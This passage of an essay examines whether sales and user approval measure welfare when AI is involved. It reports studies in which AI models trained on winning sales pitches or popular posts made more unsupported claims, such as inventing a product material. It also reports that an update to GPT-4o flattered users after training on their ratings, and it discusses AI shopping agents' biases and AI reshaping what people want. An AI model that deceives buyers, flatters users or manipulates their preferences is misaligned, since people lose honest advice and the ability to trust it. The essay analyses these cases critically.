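Other products may be traps too. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report a survey in which 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% said they would prefer a new model every two years instead of every year. These questions were hypothetical, so the percentages are much weaker evidence than the payments.

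A seller can also profit by making life worse for people who don't buy. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which marks out people who use other brands. If production were guided only by sales, the green bubbles would count as an improvement to the iPhone.

### Rewarding AI for sales

People in the social media experiments knew roughly what they were getting, but people can also buy something because they believe something false. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether AI models that learn from successful sales become less honest.

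El and Zou used two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about eight billion parameters. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product from Amazon's electronics listings. Another AI model played twenty customers with different personalities, who each read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Finally, the trained and untrained models competed to sell 1,024 new products, and a separate AI model checked the pitches for claims that the product descriptions did not support.

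| Model | What it learned from | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The original listing for one watch case did not mention its material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After training on pitches and comments, the model's pitch advertised soft, flexible silicone.

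El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different rows of the table. The 6.3% is the first row's margin over an even contest, and the 14.0% is the relative rise in the second row, from 2.28% to 2.60%. With one pitch per product, that rise is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more in relative terms, but its sales hardly improved, so it is not clear that misrepresentation increased sales.

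The same method had larger effects elsewhere. When Qwen learned to write popular social media posts about news articles, the share of its posts containing false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training, even though its posts also became more popular. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in the two models, and harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. Training for popularity therefore often, but not always, made these models less honest.

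In a separate test, real people showed a preference similar to that of the simulated customers. They compared pairs of product descriptions and said in 520 of 925 cases that the trained Llama model's version would make them more likely to buy. They did not spend any money or find out later whether the product was as described.

El and Zou's models learned from their data only once. A small advantage for false claims could matter more over repeated rounds of training. Suppose 2% of pitches contain a false claim, and customers choose those pitches 1.2 times as often as honest ones. Each round of training on the winners multiplies the ratio of false pitches to honest ones by 1.2. The share of false pitches rises to 2.4% after one round and about 11% after ten, even if nobody tells the models to lie.

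By the same calculation, the ratio would shrink if a checker removed more than one in six of the false pitches before each round, because 1.2 × 5/6 is 1. But this works only if the checker is equally likely to catch every kind of falsehood. If it never caught invented materials, pitches with invented materials would keep spreading. El and Zou's models were small even for 2025, so the experiment is best read as a demonstration of the mechanism, not as an estimate of how often today's leading models would mislead a buyer.

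### Rewarding AI for approval

An AI company can also train a model on whether users like its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

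Before the release, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong with the model's behaviour. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

Unlike El and Zou's experiment, the GPT-4o case involved a product with hundreds of millions of users. A single flattering answer can be pleasant and harmless, so a person who approves of it hasn't made a mistake. He is harmed when he relies on the same system to tell him whether to leave his job and it agrees with whatever he already thinks. Ratings of individual answers can't show this harm. The case also shows that a company can notice and reverse such a change, at least when the flattery is obvious. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its faults are weak evidence of how current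 models behave.

Advertising gives a company another reason to steer users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used an experiment in which Facebook had withheld newsfeed advertisements from a random group of users for up to nine years. Among 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in how much Facebook was worth to those with and without advertisements. Several of the researchers work for Meta, which owns Facebook.

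This is reassuring about advertisements that people can recognise and scroll past. It is less informative about an assistant that recommends a mattress during a conversation about back pain, since the user may not be able to tell the advice from the advertisement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured Facebook's value by how much people would need to be paid to give it up. Someone might require the same payment even if advertisements had led him to buy things he later regretted.

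AI companions could combine several of these problems. A company that earned money from conversations with a companion would have an incentive to prolong them, as social media companies do, and to make the companion flatter users, as models trained on ratings do. Companions could also become a trap in Bursztyn's sense. If most of a woman's friends spent their evenings with companions, she would have fewer people to meet and more reason to get one herself, even if she would prefer that nobody had one. This is an extrapolation from the social media results, and an experiment like the one on campuses could test it.

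### When the shopper is an AI agent

AI systems can also make sales diverge from welfare when they act for buyers. To test AI shopping agents for biases, Allouah and colleagues had them shop in a mock online store. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings and labels.

All the agents favoured products in the top row, though the shoppers they represented had no reason to care about the row. Different models preferred different columns. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those the store had endorsed. They responded to prices and ratings in the same direction as people do, but some models responded much more strongly than others.

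Allouah and colleagues had another AI system make small changes to a product's description to suit the agents, and the product could gain a substantial share of the market without itself changing. If a kettle's maker can win as many customers by rewording its listing as by fixing a leaking spout, and rewording costs less, a rule that rewards sales will lead the maker to reword the listing rather than fix the spout.

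These tests used models from 2025, and newer agents may have lost some of the biases or acquired others. The method matters more than the results because it lets developers find a bias before many people rely on the agent. For example, they can move the same kettle to different places on the page and check whether the agent still chooses it.

### Whether earning a living limits bad habits

Most participants in the human experiments had to work, or would soon have to. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the need to work has limited how far cultures can drift. A group whose customs left its members unable to produce anything would have become poor or died out. Once machines do the work, such a group could survive and spread.

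A similar argument applies to individuals. Suppose a man earns $3,000 a month, then starts playing an addictive game at night and misses so many shifts that he loses a third of his pay. The lost pay gives him a strong reason to stop. If he doesn't, he has less to spend, so his habit counts for less in market demand. If his $3,000 a month came from a transfer instead, he could play every night and still spend as much as before, and the game's maker would have a reliable customer.

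Wages reward output rather than welfare. A man who works 80 hours a week and never sees his children earns a living easily, while someone who falls ill may be unable to, through no fault of his own. Ending the need to earn would remove a penalty for some harmful habits and a reward for others, such as overwork.

There is little evidence that people need this penalty. Most recipients in the American cash trial kept working, and the unemployed people of Marienthal were also poor, so neither case is conclusive. The argument about whole cultures is even harder to test because it concerns changes over generations.

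In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that the need to be productive has constrained cultures and that losing this constraint is a risk, but he argues that another would remain. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status and economic influence. People whose choices helped them flourish would gain both, and others, including later generations, would copy them. He adds that people have strong instincts against dying, so an ideology that called for human extinction would struggle to find customers while people still had most of the money.

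For this to work, observers have to be able to see who is flourishing, and the Facebook experiment suggests that this can be hard. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which means that a random person who had taken the longer break would feel better about 52% of the time than a random person who had not. Someone who looked to her neighbours for guidance would learn almost nothing about whether to take the break. She might learn more about severe gambling, where the damage is large and visible.

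Imitation can also mislead people who are caught in a collective trap. A student who quits TikTok alone loses touch with her friends, so anyone watching her would conclude that quitting was a mistake. She and her friends might all flourish if they quit together, but none of them could show this by quitting alone.

Davidson's reply also relies on the idea that people who choose badly lose economic influence. They would lose little if everyone received the same transfer each month. But if people lived on capital, someone who kept buying harmful things might have to sell his shares, and more careful people would account for more of demand. Market demand would then track welfare better partly because the people who most needed help had dropped out of it.

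The self-control experiment gives Davidson some support. When people had an effective way to limit their own use, nearly nine in ten tried it, without waiting for the culture to change. He says that his reply is not conclusive, and he describes a future in which it fails, where firms sell increasingly addictive and flattering AI products, most people prefer systems that play down the risks, and the few who object lose ground. Both that future and the one in which his reply holds are conjectures. The experiments show that people often notice when a product has too strong a hold on them, but not whether they would still notice if that hold were much better hidden.

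### When AI can change what people want

The discussion so far has assumed that people have wants of their own, even if they fail to act on them. Economists usually take those wants as given. That assumption fits a five-year-old less well, because her parents can change what she wants by explaining consequences, taking her somewhere new or raising her in their religion. She also knows too little to protect herself in a bargain with an adult. Adults dealing with AI systems far more capable than they are might be in a similar position.

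Because children are vulnerable, societies protect them from some influences and don't leave every choice to them. The law lets firms advertise sweets to them but forbids adults to groom them for sex, and parents make most of their important decisions. If adults needed comparable protection from AI, a government could no longer treat their purchases as conclusive evidence of what was good for them. Most countries already make exceptions of this kind for addictive drugs and gambling while leaving people free to choose in most other matters, so a government could restrict some choices without restricting them all.

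The comparison with parents is too comforting, because most parents want their children to do well, and children eventually grow up and can judge what their parents did. A company's AI system might not serve its users' interests, and its users might never be able to judge what it did. On the other hand, adults could use their own AI systems to check what others told them, as Davidson hopes, which young children can't do.

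A firm might change people's wants because that is cheaper than satisfying them. Suppose a customer will pay $30 for a good chair that costs $20 to make, and $5 for a novelty that costs $2. The chair brings a profit of $10. If an AI system can persuade him for $10 that the novelty is worth $30, the novelty brings a profit of $18. A system that maximized profit would choose persuasion, and the sales figures would show that the customer wanted the novelty at $30.

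A customer whom a machine has worn down might really want the chair by the time he buys it. If welfare means satisfied preferences, we have to decide whether to judge his life by his old preferences or his new ones, and we can't decide that from records of what he bought. People's wants also change when they learn to read or fall in love, and few would call those changes harmful. Someone has to distinguish customers who have learned something about chairs from those a machine has worn down.

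El and Zou's results and the GPT-4o update are evidence that training for sales or approval can make a model's output more misleading or more flattering. Neither shows that an AI system can permanently change what adults want in every part of their lives. That claim is a conjecture about more capable systems, supported mainly by the comparison with children.

### Paying for benefit

If sales reward the wrong things, customers could try paying suppliers for how much they benefit them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose AI-run intermediaries that would negotiate with suppliers on behalf of thousands of consumers. The intermediary would pay an AI assistant company according to how much it had contributed to its users' lives, judged by the users' own values, rather than for subscriptions or hours of use. A gym could likewise earn more when its members stayed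 fit and energetic, instead of collecting fees from people who never came.

Edelman and colleagues object to revealed preference because it mixes people's values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. A man who puts his career before his family looks the same in the data whether he is ambitious or afraid of his boss. They would identify a person's values by asking what he focuses on when making a choice that matters to him. If a user says he wants to be healthy, for example, an assistant might find out whether he cares about living as long as possible or about having the energy to enjoy himself.

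One method uses AI interviews to collect such values and then asks people which are wiser to follow in a given situation. In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its results were fair, even if their own value did not win. This shows that people can accept a system for describing values, but not that a supplier paid by such a system would make their lives better.

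An intermediary has an advantage over individual shoppers because it can act for a whole group. It could offer every student on a campus a contract that took effect only if most of them left TikTok together, which no student could arrange alone. Edelman and colleagues list how to price such effects on other people among the questions they have not solved.

Measuring the benefit is harder. Suppose an intermediary pays an assistant company $1 for each point by which users' reported well-being rises. An hour of patient help with a user's debts raises his score by two points, and an hour of praise raises it by three, so the company will supply praise. The contract replaces sales with another imperfect measure and gives the company a reason to exploit that measure's faults.

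Using several measures would make this harder, but the measures can give different results, as life satisfaction and mental health did for the Swedish lottery winners and the refugees who received cash. Someone would have to decide how much each measure counted, which means choosing between accounts of welfare. Users could choose for themselves, but then the company would have a reason to influence their choices.

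The intermediary would also have to find out what its users' lives would have been like without the service. Otherwise, a company could sign up people who were about to get better anyway. A randomised trial would solve this, but real benefits are often small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the intermediary would need about 4,400 people with the service and 4,400 without it. A trial of that size is possible with a large group of customers, but it can't show what the assistant did for one person. Some benefits also take years to appear, as they did for the Cherokee children, and the supplier would want to be paid sooner.

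Edelman and colleagues suggest that governments could instead put higher taxes on economic activity that harms people, such as the sale of addictive products. A tax would not require everyone to join an intermediary, but officials would need much the same measurements to decide what to tax.

A more modest contract could build on the self-control experiment. An assistant company might be paid only for hours that users had planned in advance, or that they said a week later they would choose again. These hours would be easy to measure without a general theory of a good life, and the company would have much less reason to keep people online past midnight. The contract would not help students who would choose TikTok again as long as their friends were on it, or a man whose wants the assistant had already changed.
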